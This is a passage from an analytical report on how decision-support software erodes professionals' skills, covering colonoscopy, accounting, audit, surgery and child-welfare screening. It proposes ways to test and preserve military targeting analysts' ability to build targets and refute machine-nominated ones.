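Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at a centre in Japan with AI in half of its examination rooms. They compared 4,712 matched patients and found that detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. In those rooms, doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving, and weaker ones stayed about the same. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

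Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, also noticed in the Japanese figures that doctors working without AI found 31 invasive cancers, while doctors working with it found 16. They suggest that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team points out that the numbers are small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across. A doctor would probably see something that size whether or not the software drew a box around it, so the two groups of patients may just have differed. The worry still applies to targeting, since software that is good at finding lorries could draw analysts' attention away from whatever it cannot detect.

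The largest recent study covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. In *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026), Calafiore reports that detection rose from 50.7 to 54.9 per cent after the devices arrived. Because these doctors had the devices available, the study, like the army's exercises with Maven, doesn't show whether people's unaided skill changed. An accompanying editorial warned that the device might be a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until somebody removes it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence against this in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They found better quality measures later among doctors who had trained with AI, but they studied only six doctors.

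### The accountants who had stopped thinking about depreciation

The clearest case of professionals who could not do their work after losing their software comes from a northern European accounting firm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues interviewed 16 people, some of them several times, at the firm and related organisations between 2016 and 2020.

The firm's accountants kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value each year. The accounting rules and the tax rules for calculating that loss differ, and an accountant who lets a mismatch between the two sets of figures build up for several years may find it very hard to trace. The written rules give little practical guidance, so people mostly learn the work by doing it.

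In 2008 the firm bought software that did the calculations and produced a finished tax form. It worked extremely well, and queries from the tax office, once routine, almost stopped. In 2015, to simplify the firm's IT, managers replaced it with a general accounting system that couldn't do this, and the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Three experienced accountants told the researchers that they were struggling.

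Rinta-Kahila and colleagues trace this to complacency. Because the software was always right, the accountants gradually stopped doing three things:

- following what it did with the figures;
- keeping up with changes in tax law;
- checking its reports before sending them off.

One of them, Sue, said that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Another, Mary, copied the software's suggested answers into her replies to the tax office. Both were legally responsible for the results.

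All three kinds of loss seem to have occurred in this firm. Sue joined years before the software arrived and had done the work by hand, so her loss looks like decay. Mary and a colleague, Amy, started around the time the software arrived or later and never learned the harder cases, which is non-acquisition. The firm had made one accountant responsible for keeping everyone else's knowledge up to date. That accountant disliked the decision to drop the software and left soon afterwards, so the firm lost its main remaining expert when it needed one.

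The software could display the reasoning behind its figures, and the firm ran internal training. The accountants rarely opened the explanations, and Amy recalled tuning out of the training because she felt the software already covered everything. Analysts might likewise ignore a link to the raw intercepts on a nomination screen. The software also freed a lot of time. One accountant said people could use that time to understand the subject better, but they mostly spent it on other tasks. This counts against Cukor's hope that analysts who no longer have to gather information will do more analysis.

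Nobody tested the accountants, so it is uncertain how much skill they lost. The researchers relied on people's memories, and even accountants who had lost no skill would have resented going back to spreadsheets. The researchers also focused on this firm because it had the problem, so the case doesn't show how common such losses are. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) appears to describe the same case, so the two papers shouldn't count as separate evidence.

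The loss was at least partly reversible. The accountants relearned the work by doing it, and one said that checking figures in a spreadsheet was painstaking but made the whole process clear to her. According to Rinta-Kahila (2024), the accounting manager still considers automated software highly beneficial and thinks complacency left his team unprepared. He may be right about the benefit, because seven years of nearly error-free tax forms could well outweigh some months of struggle. The consequences would be much worse for a targeting unit that had to relearn its work during a war.

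### What auditors could list from memory

Large audit firms give their auditors software that guides them through examining a company's accounts. Firms differ in how much the software leaves to the auditor's judgment. Dowling, Leech and Moroney (2008), in *Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users*, used this difference to look for long-term effects at three major international firms. They asked auditors to list, without the software, the main business risks for clients in an industry they knew. Auditors whose usual software gave them less support listed more of the relevant risks.

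The task is closer to refutation than anything the endoscopists did. The auditors had to think of the risks themselves, as our analyst had to think of the irrigation merchant, rather than just recognise them from a prompt. Listing many things that might be wrong with a company doesn't prove that an auditor would spot the problem in a real audit, but an auditor who never thinks of a risk is unlikely to look for it.

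The mechanism is harder to identify. Dowling and colleagues tested the auditors only once, so those with more supportive software may have forgotten the risks or never learned them. Nobody assigned the auditors to firms at random, and a firm that trusts its staff to think might choose less restrictive software and also hire and train people differently. The sample size that matters most is the number of firms, which is only three, however many auditors took the test.

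Better software may avoid the problem. *Can Knowledge-Based Systems Be Designed to Counteract Deskilling Effects?* describes an experiment in which novice accountants used a system for three days. Those who were shown explanations automatically organised their knowledge more like experts than those who were not. At the accounting firm, users had to open the explanations themselves. The experiment was too short to show whether people would still read automatic explanations after seven years.

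### Trainee surgeons with nothing to do

Surgical robots changed who does the work, and that affected what trainees could learn. They are an odd comparison for software that nominates targets, because a surgeon controls them throughout and they do not diagnose or decide anything.

*Shadow Learning* (Beane, 2018) draws on two years of observing robotic and traditional surgery at five hospitals, and on interviews with surgeons and trainees at 13 more. In traditional surgery, trainees learned by gradually taking on more of the operation. Robotic surgery gave them a much smaller part, presumably because a surgeon at the controls needs less help. Beane told UC Santa Barbara that trainees "get ten to twenty times less practice". He wrote in The Conversation that only a minority found effective ways around this, and they did so outside approved training methods.

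This is a slightly unexpected kind of non-acquisition, because the skill trainees failed to gain was robotic surgery itself, not the older technique it replaced. The equivalent in targeting would be a recruit who cannot build a target by hand and isn't much good with the software either, because he watches while one veteran uses it to do everything. The army's 20-person cell raises this possibility if many people in the much larger Iraq cell were juniors who learned by doing small pieces of the work under supervision.

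Beane watched the trainees, so his evidence on what they were allowed to do is good. His evidence on how their skills turned out is weaker, because establishing that would require testing surgeons who had trained in different ways.

### Call screeners who overrode the score

The best evidence that workers don't simply follow the machine comes from the people who screen calls about suspected child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. They decide whether each report needs an investigation, and software gives them a score for the risk to the children involved. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that screeners often overrode scores that were wrong because the software had miscalculated its inputs, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a report with a very high score.

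They could do so because they also had the call, in which somebody had just described the child's situation, and the county's records. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains in its summary of the research that screeners could look up the correct family history even when the software had used a wrong version. Screeners also drew on their experience of such calls to send some low-scoring cases for investigation.

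Raw intercepts and imagery may give an analyst checking a nomination what the call gives a screener. But a screener has to deal with the call to do her job, whereas the analyst can often approve a nomination without opening the intercepts. Under the male-only check that +972 Magazine's sources described, officers needed only to hear a voice, regardless of what it was saying.

Targeting reviewers are less likely than the screeners to have correct records in front of them. Better information about the Minab school and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade had been recorded, but not in the databases that reviewers used. In the case of the irrigation merchant, no record would contradict the nomination. The screeners noticed that a score disagreed with the facts, which is easier than noticing that correct facts have an innocent explanation.

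Screeners also handle every report, including those the software rates as low risk, so they can catch its omissions as well as its false alarms. An analyst who checks nominations sees only what the software has put forward, so she gets no practice at spotting targets it missed, such as a rocket store.

The study shows that skilled people don't automatically defer to a machine when they have independent evidence and the authority to disagree. It doesn't show that the screeners would keep their judgment after ten years with the scores. Many of them had presumably done the job before the software existed, like the veterans in a targeting unit.

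### How these jobs compare with targeting

Three of these occupations can be set beside targeting on the features most likely to affect skill:

| | Colonoscopy | Fixed-asset accounting | Child-welfare screening | Targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Laboratory tests of growths removed; missed ones may stay hidden for years | Queries from the tax office | Later reports about the same family | Damage reports that rarely show what the target was |
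| Pace | About ten minutes of inspection in Norway | Not reported | A decision on each report | 20 seconds to five hours in Israeli accounts |
| Raw evidence | On the screen throughout | Available but rarely opened | Part of the job | Often available, but sometimes optional |
| Staff | 27.6 years' experience on average in Poland | Up to 15 years at the firm; key expert left | Not reported | 76 per cent of US Air Force combat-wing intelligence staff in their first such posting in early 2011 |
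| Work without the aid | 47 per cent of examinations in Poland after AI arrived | None for seven years | 7.5 per cent of reports had no score | Not reported |

Targeting has the worst feedback of the four. An endoscopist who removes a harmless growth soon learns from the laboratory that it was harmless, and accountants used to get a letter when they filed a bad tax form. But feedback did not protect the accountants, because the software made so few mistakes that the letters stopped.

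A slower pace would help analysts refute a target, but the accountants' experience suggests that it isn't enough to keep analysts in practice. The accountants had more time once the software arrived and still stopped checking its reports. Access to raw evidence made little difference to them either. The screeners differed in that they could not do their work without that evidence.

People who did less work without the aid generally seem to have lost more skill. The accountants did none for seven years and apparently lost the most. The Japanese doctors moved between rooms with and without AI and didn't get worse. The Polish doctors are an exception, because they did almost half of their examinations unaided and still found fewer adenomas. Regular unaided work may not be enough to prevent a decline, or the patients may explain the fall. Nobody has published how often targeting analysts work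 without the software. A unit that works without it only during outages is closer to the accounting firm than to the clinics.

Staff turnover may matter more in targeting than in any of the other jobs. A Polish endoscopist with 27 years' experience has worked unaided for most of a career and will probably still be in the job five years after the new software arrives. Military staff move on much sooner, so a unit could lose almost all its skill at building targets even if no individual analyst got worse. If a third of its analysts left each year, and every replacement had only ever checked nominations, 30 per cent of the analysts would have experience of building targets after three years and 9 per cent after six.

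## How to measure skill loss among targeting analysts

A military could measure fairly directly whether its analysts are losing skill by repeatedly testing the same people on cases whose answers the evaluators already know. Hospitals, airports and forensic laboratories run tests like this. Nobody seems to have published one for targeting analysts, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect their users' skills. An armed force, or an outside evaluator with the right clearances, could run the following test in about four days per analyst.

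### Three tasks

In the first task, the analyst builds a target without a machine nomination. She gets an archive of intercepts, images and source reports from one district, a question such as where an armed group keeps its rockets, and one working day. The evaluators prepare answers to likely requests in advance, but she sees them only if she asks, for example for morning imagery of a yard. Some archives should contain no rocket store, so that naming the most suspicious building isn't always right. Markers count the right and wrong buildings she proposes, and check whether she noticed that two sources were really one and what she listed as unknown.

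In the second task, she judges 40 nominations, 20 sound and 20 false, with 15 minutes for each. She can open the raw reporting behind every one. She approves or rejects it and rates her confidence from 1 to 5, and the evaluators don't tell her how many are false. The false ones should include different kinds of error:

- an old record of a site that has since changed, as at Minab;
- a wrong location, as in Belgrade;
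- a militant's phone that his brother now carries;
- an irrigation merchant's yard, where every listed fact is true.

The evaluators leave out nominations that raise legal problems, so the only good reason to reject one is a wrong description. They also hide the software's score on a random half of the nominations. If analysts catch the merchant only when the score is hidden, the problem is automation bias.

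In the third task, the analyst reads ten more nominations, some of them sound, and writes down what evidence would refute each one and where she would look for it. She could correctly reject the merchant's yard on a hunch, but she is unlikely to guess that a merchant's deliveries would peak before planting rather than before rocket launches. That answer would get full marks, "order more imagery" would get a few, and "insufficient evidence" would get none.

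Analysts should judge the 40 nominations before they write about refutation, because writing about it would remind them to look for innocent explanations. Each task should use a different district, and everyone should get the same time limits. In the first task, analysts who run out of time could submit what they have and then keep working for two more hours. Markers would score both versions, which would help separate analysts who are slow from those who no longer know what to do.

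A checklist would cost much less than testing analysts. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares the two approaches for AI in areas such as hiring and medicine. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the human overseer has been trained and has a stop button, but not that she would notice a wrong output. Testing whether she would notice takes expertise and money, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test. For a unit of 20 analysts, the test described here would take 80 working days a year, plus the time to prepare the cases.

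### Whom to compare, and how often

Each form of skill loss needs its own comparison:

| Comparison | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Veterans who use the software heavily and veterans who use it lightly, each tested over several years | Skill decay, if heavy users' scores fall further |
| Recruits who have only checked nominations and recruits with equal service who trained by building targets | Non-acquisition |
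| Everyone in the unit this year and everyone in it in earlier years | Organisational loss, if the average falls while the scores of those who stay hold up |

Evaluators need more than a comparison of recruits with veterans, because an analyst with one year's service should do worse than one with nine, whatever tools they use. Evaluators should identify heavy users from the software's logs, since analysts may misremember how often they opened the raw reporting.

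Analysts who use the software may differ in other ways from those who don't, because a commander might give it to the strongest analysts or the busiest section. If the software reaches units in stages, the military could draw lots for the order and test everyone before the first installation, which would give much better evidence of whether the software causes skill loss. Units that already have the software can no longer get a baseline, but they can start following their recruits now. Evaluators should also test people who are about to leave, because a unit whose weakest analysts quit could appear to be improving.

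Repeated tests need new cases each year. If the second year's cases happened to be harder, everyone would seem to have lost skill, so half the analysts should take version A first and half version B, and then swap. An annual test also gives analysts practice, which could hide a loss of skill by partly repairing it. *Radiologist Self-training* describes a programme that gives Australian breast radiologists a new set of 60 cases every year, and cites research in which regular annual practice raised their diagnostic performance by up to 30 per cent. Testing some analysts for the first time in the second or third year would show how much of any improvement came from practice.

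Someone outside the unit should hold the answers, and the markers should not know which group an analyst belongs to. Analysts should see the answers only after the evaluators have retired the cases.

### Skill and readiness to reject

An analyst who rejects fewer false nominations than before may have become worse at recognising them, or she may have become more willing to approve any nomination. Signal detection theory offers a way to distinguish the two.

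The theory assumes that each nomination leaves the analyst with some amount of doubt. False nominations raise more doubt on average than sound ones, but the amount varies within each kind, so a sound nomination can raise more doubt than a false one. The theory models the doubt raised by each kind as a bell curve, with the same spread for both. The analyst rejects any nomination that raises more doubt than some cut-off.

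Her results therefore depend on her sensitivity and her readiness to reject. Her sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the averages of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. Her readiness to reject is where she puts the cut-off.

Suppose an analyst first rejects 70 per cent of false nominations and 10 per cent of sound ones. On a bell curve, the top 10 per cent starts 1.282 standard deviations above the average, so her cut-off for rejection is that far above the average sound nomination. The top 70 per cent starts 0.524 standard deviations below the average, so the cut-off is that far below the average false nomination. Her d′, the distance between the two averages, is therefore 1.282 + 0.524 = 1.806, or about 1.81.

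The general formula is d′ = z(share of false nominations rejected) − z(share of sound nominations rejected), where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. Spreadsheets can do this conversion. A year later she rejects only 40 per cent of the false nominations. What this means depends on how she treats the sound ones:

| | False ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Calculation | d′ |
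|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 70% | 10% | 0.524 − (−1.282) | 1.81 |
| Later, if she has become readier to approve | 40% | 2% | −0.253 − (−2.054) | 1.80 |
| Later, if her discrimination has worsened | 40% | 10% | −0.253 − (−1.282) | 1.03 |

In the second row, d′ is unchanged apart from rounding. The analyst can tell false nominations from sound ones as well as before, but she needs more doubt before she rejects one. In the third row, she is as suspicious of sound nominations as before but misses twice as many false ones. Shown one false and one sound nomination side by side, she would pick out the false one about 90 per cent of the time with a d′ of 1.81 and about 77 per cent of the time with a d′ of 1.03. Guessing, which corresponds to a d′ of zero, would be right 50 per cent of the time.

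The approval rate cannot separate these explanations, even though it is the figure a unit is most likely to have. Suppose 10 per cent of the nominations she sees at work are false. She approves 84 per cent of all nominations at first, and a year later she approves 87 per cent. At least three stories fit:

| What changed | False ones rejected | Sound ones rejected | Share of nominations that are false | Approval rate | d′ |
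|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her discrimination worsened | 40% | 10% | 10% | 87% | 1.03 |
| She became slightly readier to approve | 64% | 7.4% | 10% | 87% | 1.81 |
| The software improved | 70% | 10% | 5% | 87% | 1.81 |

Evaluators can tell which explanation is true only if they know which nominations were false. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a similar point about AI aids in general: measuring accuracy and agreement with the AI does not reveal whether an aid has changed how much evidence people require. The method also has a military precedent. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) presents a mathematical model in which a human and an automated module have separate sensitivities and cut-offs for classifying things as legitimate targets or noise, but it does not test analysts.

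An analyst may let more false nominations through even if her d′ is unchanged. If she rejects 40 per cent of them, 60 in every 100 get through, compared with 30 before, whether or not she has lost any skill. If only her cut-off has shifted, a commander might correct it with an order, but an order could not restore lost discrimination. A lower d′ doesn't prove skill decay either, since she may have been tired, or the second set of false nominations may have been harder.

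The bell curves are also an assumption. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend that airports use a second measure of discrimination, A′, alongside d′. The confidence ratings in the second task help too, because they show how the analyst would have done with a stricter or looser cut-off.

Half the nominations in the test are false, which is probably far more than analysts see at work. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from experiments in which people searched pictures for something that was either common or rare. When it was rare, people became much less ready to say they had found it, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. If the same is true of targeting, d′ from the test should carry over to the job better than the rejection rates. However, searching pictures is very different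 from weighing intercepts, and smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which could indicate publication bias.

### Fake guns in real luggage

Airports have tested their baggage screeners during ordinary work for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects something, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, she examines the bag again without it.

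*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million of these fake items, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Fake items appeared in 2.9 per cent of bags. The study compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fake items also caught more real ones. The odds of passing a covert test were nearly 50 per cent higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score. From the average pass rate of 79 per cent, that would be a rise to about 85 per cent, so the scores help predict whether a screener will catch a real item, but far from perfectly.

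Scoring an individual screener reliably takes many test items. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fake items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which they consider enough for comparing groups. For decisions about an individual, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 items. The required number rose as screeners' scores approached 100 per cent, because a test that almost everyone passes can't distinguish good screeners from excellent ones.

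The biggest limitation is that the airport recorded only how many fake items each screener caught. Screeners also reject bags for oversized bottles of liquid, and the system couldn't separate those rejections from false alarms. Buser and colleagues therefore could not calculate d′, and if a screener's score fell, the airport could not tell whether she had become worse at spotting guns or just less inclined to stop people. A targeting test would also need to record what analysts do with sound nominations.

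The fakes also have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images. About a third of the images showed a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a bomb passing through the heel of a shoe. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2025) later tested 83 screeners in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* and found that badly aligned fakes were easier to spot, but the overall effect was small. They estimate that the airport's screeners would have missed 12.8 per cent of fakes without this flaw, compared with 11.7 per cent with it.

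Faking a nomination convincingly is much harder than faking a gun in a bag, which takes only one image. A false nomination needs a phone record, intercepts and satellite images that agree with each other and with everything else the analyst can look up. It also has to hold up if she phones a colleague who knows the town and asks about the building.

Planting test cases may also change the skill being measured. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students look for a rare letter T among Ls. The students found more Ts when the researchers mixed in extra trials with known Ts. In another experiment with two different letters, the benefit depended on how often the matching letter appeared in the extra trials. By analogy, planting false nominations involving merchants might make analysts better at noticing merchants but no better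 at noticing a borrowed phone. Their scores would then overstate how well they catch other errors.

### Finding cases with known answers

Evaluators can test analysts on a case only if they know what the building really was, and strikes seldom reveal that. *Personal and Network Dynamics in Performance of Knowledge Workers* describes a breast-screening test set that offers a model. Biopsies had confirmed all 20 cancers, and the 40 normal cases had been verified, less conclusively, by a clear result at another screening two years later.

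Evaluators can get reliable answers about targets from at least three sources. Ground troops sometimes search a site after a war, so evaluators could give analysts the old reporting on it and withhold what the troops found. But troops don't choose sites at random, and the ones they search may be unusually suspicious. Evaluators could also run an exercise on home soil, where they can ask the owner of a site what it is for. Or they could invent a town, where they would know every answer but could include only the mistakes they thought of.

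A test set in an invented town also cannot measure area knowledge. An analyst with good tradecraft could score well on it even if she no longer knew what residents of her own district call the mill. The test should therefore include old cases from places the analysts cover, with the names left in.

Evaluators probably have to drop every case whose correct answer is disputed. The remaining cases will be clearer than those analysts face at work, so analysts will score better on the test than they perform on the job.

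Real errors may be too rare to replace constructed test cases. If one nomination in 100 is false, an analyst who checks 20 a day needs 100 working days to see 20 false ones. If the rate is one in 900, as in Hamre's count for the 1999 air campaign, she needs 900 days. In either case, someone must still identify which 20 were false. Breast screening has the same problem. *Look how far we have come* reports that only about 8 to 15 women per 1,000 screened in rich countries have cancer, and that clinical audits can take several years to collect enough data to rate a mammogram reader.

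### Small units and secrecy

One analyst's results are weak evidence of skill loss. Suppose her d′ falls from 1.81 to 1.03 between two tests, each with 20 false and 20 sound nominations. With so few cases, her true change could plausibly be anything from a gain of about 0.5 to a loss of about 2.1. If five analysts show the same average fall, the range narrows to a loss of between 0.2 and 1.4, and with 20 analysts it narrows to between 0.5 and 1.1. The group ranges assume that every analyst changes by the same amount, so the real ones would be wider.

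The test is weakest at measuring how often analysts reject sound nominations. With 20 sound nominations, a single test barely distinguishes an analyst who rejects 2 per cent of them from one who rejects 10 per cent, because the first will usually reject none and the second will reject two on average. The difference is much clearer across 20 analysts, at about 8 rejections out of 400 compared with 40. A rejection rate of zero also makes d′ infinite. Caruso and colleagues handled perfect scores with a standard correction that, with 20 cases, would replace 0 per cent with 2.5 per cent.

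A cell of 20 people, like the one the 18th Airborne Corps used in its exercises, is just big enough to detect a large drop in the group's overall skill. Splitting it into veterans and recruits, and then into heavy and light users, leaves about five people in each group, so several units would have to take the same test and pool their results. Pooling also makes it harder to trace a poor score to a particular person.

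Secrecy limits who can run the test and who can check it. A unit that tests its own analysts has an interest in good results, so the evaluators should report to someone above its commander. They could publish the method and the size of any change without revealing the cases. An outside university could also test retired analysts and reservists on an invented town. That would give some evidence about tradecraft, but not about current area knowledge, and former analysts may have lost skill because they left the job.

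### Test targets and live strikes

People often do better when they know they are being tested. *Blind testing in firearms* notes that announced tests may inflate forensic examiners' accuracy, partly because examiners may behave differently during a test. So there is a case for slipping test nominations into analysts' ordinary work, much as airports use fake guns to test screeners.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has tested its analysts by submitting fake cases as real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how a separate quality team prepared the cases, with invented suspects and real police packaging, and submitted them through the police property room. Between 2015 and 2018 the team submitted 973 samples. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests, though they may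 have had other suspicions they didn't report.

The team also had to keep fake suspects out of the state and national databases. It had permission to register five sets of fingerprints under false names in the local police database, and it used prints from staff volunteers. It used these prints only in test cases about burglaries and other non-violent crimes, because the laboratory searched prints from such crimes only in the local database. For DNA, the laboratory checked every unknown profile against an internal list of staff and purchased samples, which stopped test profiles from entering the national system.

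The danger is far greater in targeting than in screening, because a fake gun that gets past a screener can't hurt anyone, while an analyst who misses a fake nomination has approved coordinates where somebody may live. Planners could have the software delete the nomination after she approves it, but another user might copy it first, or the deletion might fail. Bad records can stay in a targeting database for years, as the one for Minab did.

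Militaries should keep test nominations off any network that can pass a target to a weapon. Evaluators could approximate ordinary conditions by replaying a past week of work on a separate system, with a few false nominations mixed in. Analysts would know they were in an exercise but not which nominations were false. Evaluators could also put the coordinates in a format that live strike software cannot read.

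Analysts tested on a separate system will probably try harder than usual, but that matters less for measuring skill than for measuring everyday performance. The test shows whether an analyst can still refute a target when she has time and a reason to try. If analysts do well on it while investigators keep finding that the unit approved bad targets, the analysts have probably kept their skill, and the commander should look at their deadlines, their orders, and how the software presents its scores.

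## What keeps the skill in practice

Some remedies help an analyst check today's nominations better, and others aim to preserve her ability to build and refute targets years from now. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a way to tell these effects apart. It separates the immediate effect an algorithm has on people's decisions while they have it from the long-term effect, which is the difference between their unaided decisions after long use and the ones they would have made if they had never had it. Most experiments on remedies measure only the immediate effect, and apparently nobody has tried any of the remedies on targeting analysts.

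### A manual build every ten weeks

The most direct remedy is for analysts to keep building some targets from raw reporting, without seeing the machine's nominations. A hypothetical cell of 20 analysts, each working 40 hours a week, has 800 hours a week. If it reserves 10 per cent of that time, or 80 hours, for manual builds that take 40 hours each, it completes two a week, and each analyst builds one every ten weeks, or about five a year.

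This practice takes fairly little time away from checking nominations. If each analyst checks 20 nominations a day, the cell checks 2,000 a week and spends 24 minutes on each. With a tenth less time, it could check 1,800, or still check 2,000 at just under 22 minutes each. In return, the cell gets two hand-built targets a week, some of which may be sites the software missed.

Retention research suggests that ten weeks is a tolerable gap for a veteran. The 2025 review of procedural skills found that people lose half their accuracy in six and a half months. If they lose the same proportion every week, they would lose roughly a fifth in ten weeks. Our analyst has built targets for six years, so she would probably lose less, and each build should restore some of what she lost. But the retention studies mostly followed people through one long gap and did not test a schedule of repeated practice.

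Five builds a year look much too few for a recruit, who has nothing to retain yet.

Analysts would learn more from building targets if somebody challenged their work. An analyst could spend 36 of her 40 hours building and the other four trying to refute a colleague's target folder. This would take no extra time, and it would give the colleague some of the feedback that strikes rarely provide.

### What airlines ask of their pilots

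The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, reported in a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), that an analysis of flight data had found more manual handling errors. The agency said that continuous use of the autopilot does not reinforce a pilot's manual skills, and asked airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. The agency's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) went further, suggesting that pilots periodically fly whole departures and arrivals by hand.

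The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), the longest guidance, treats manual flying as partly mental work, which can include navigating without the moving map or the flight management computer. The FAA says accident and incident reports show a pattern of manual flying errors in abnormal situations that relate to weak cognitive skills. The Boeing 747 pilots' navigation errors fit that pattern.

None of these documents sets a number of hours. The FAA tells airlines to avoid quotas such as ten hours a month "unless based on validated scientific evidence", and to leave the choice to the captain. Reserving 10 per cent of a targeting cell's time would be such a quota. But a captain can wait for a quiet flight in good weather, while a commander who always wants more targets may never have a quiet week, so a rough quota is probably better than none in targeting, as long as nobody treats 10 per cent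 as a research finding.

There is little evidence that the advice works. The advice is not binding, and the FAA drew up a survey asking what airlines had done in response to the 2017 alert and how pilots maintain their skills. The best evidence is still the link between recent practice and precise flying among long-haul and short-haul pilots. No airline seems to have published a trial that randomly assigned pilots to fly by hand more often.

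The FAA also warns that pilots come to know the standard hand-flown exercises so well that their performance may not show their underlying skill. It recommends surprises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out with no guidance from the instruments or air traffic control. Likewise, a targeting cell could switch off its software without notice and give analysts a question they have not seen before.

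If all 20 analysts did this for two days every quarter, it would take 1,280 hours a year, or about 25 a week. Two days is too short for one person to build a target, but a pair would have 32 hours and could finish most of one. The exercise might also expose problems unrelated to memory, such as expired passwords for the raw databases. But it only prepares the cell for an outage. To rehearse a silent failure, the cell would have to leave the software on and plant false nominations in an exercise on a separate system.

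### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

A less demanding idea is to change the screen so that analysts have to think before they accept a nomination. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 Americans recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time.

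In one forcing design, participants answered first and could then change their answer. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's advice, and in the third, they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants either got the advice immediately, with an explanation, or had no AI.

| | No AI | Advice with explanation | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
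| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance without losing the benefit of good advice, but most of the over-reliance remained. When the AI was wrong, people did best without it. The three designs did not differ significantly, which is rather discouraging for judgement-first screens. Participants who answered first had presumably been right about as often as those with no AI, so many of them must have given up a correct answer after seeing a different one from the AI.

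The system could keep the analyst's first judgement on record and make her explain any change, though the experiment did not test that. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so analysts might press for a quicker interface.

Two other experiments are more favourable. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, people judged whether defendants were guilty. When the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing its assessment were more accurate than those who had seen it one step earlier, even though it was no longer on the screen when they judged. So hiding a score after an analyst has read it may be too late, and a second reviewer should not see it either.

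The other experiment tested whether people resisted bad advice. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and gave a reason for it. Those who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's recommendation were less likely to copy a misleading one, both in their plan and in their reason.

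The method does not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about violence risk in psychiatry, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An analyst who has to open six databases to check a nomination may not bother, even if the explanation is good.

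Which question reviewers are asked also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking them to identify the assumptions behind a plan reduced over-reliance most and did not increase mental effort. Asking how the result would change if a step were different worked less well, although users thought it more helpful, and asking both questions may have been worse than asking one. In the case of the walled yard, it would be better to ask what the nomination assumes, such as that "the pipes" are rockets.

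In targeting, the analyst cannot judge entirely before the machine does, because its nomination brings the building to her attention. But the screen could at first show her only the address and the raw reporting, so that she judges what the place is before seeing the machine's assessment. She would then practise weighing sources and thinking of the irrigation merchant, though not searching for a building that nobody has named. If this took an extra ten minutes for every nomination, the cell would need 333 hours a week, over 40 per cent of its time. Doing it for one nomination in ten would take 33 hours.

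None of these experiments tested whether people kept a skill. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) came closer, because it tested people after removing the aid. Its 704 participants worked on fraction problems, most of them with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had been asking for and what that meant for their learning. The message roughly halved their odds of asking for a complete answer and made their odds of solving a later problem unaided about 50 per cent higher (odds ratio 1.51, 95 per cent interval 0.98 to 2.33).

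The interval barely includes an effect of zero. There may also have been little harm to prevent, since people with the ordinary assistant solved 62 per cent of the test problems and people without AI solved 65 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Awarding points for using less help had no clear effect on either outcome.

A targeting unit could send a similar message with almost no effort. Its software could show each analyst every Friday how many of her nominations she had approved without opening the raw reporting.

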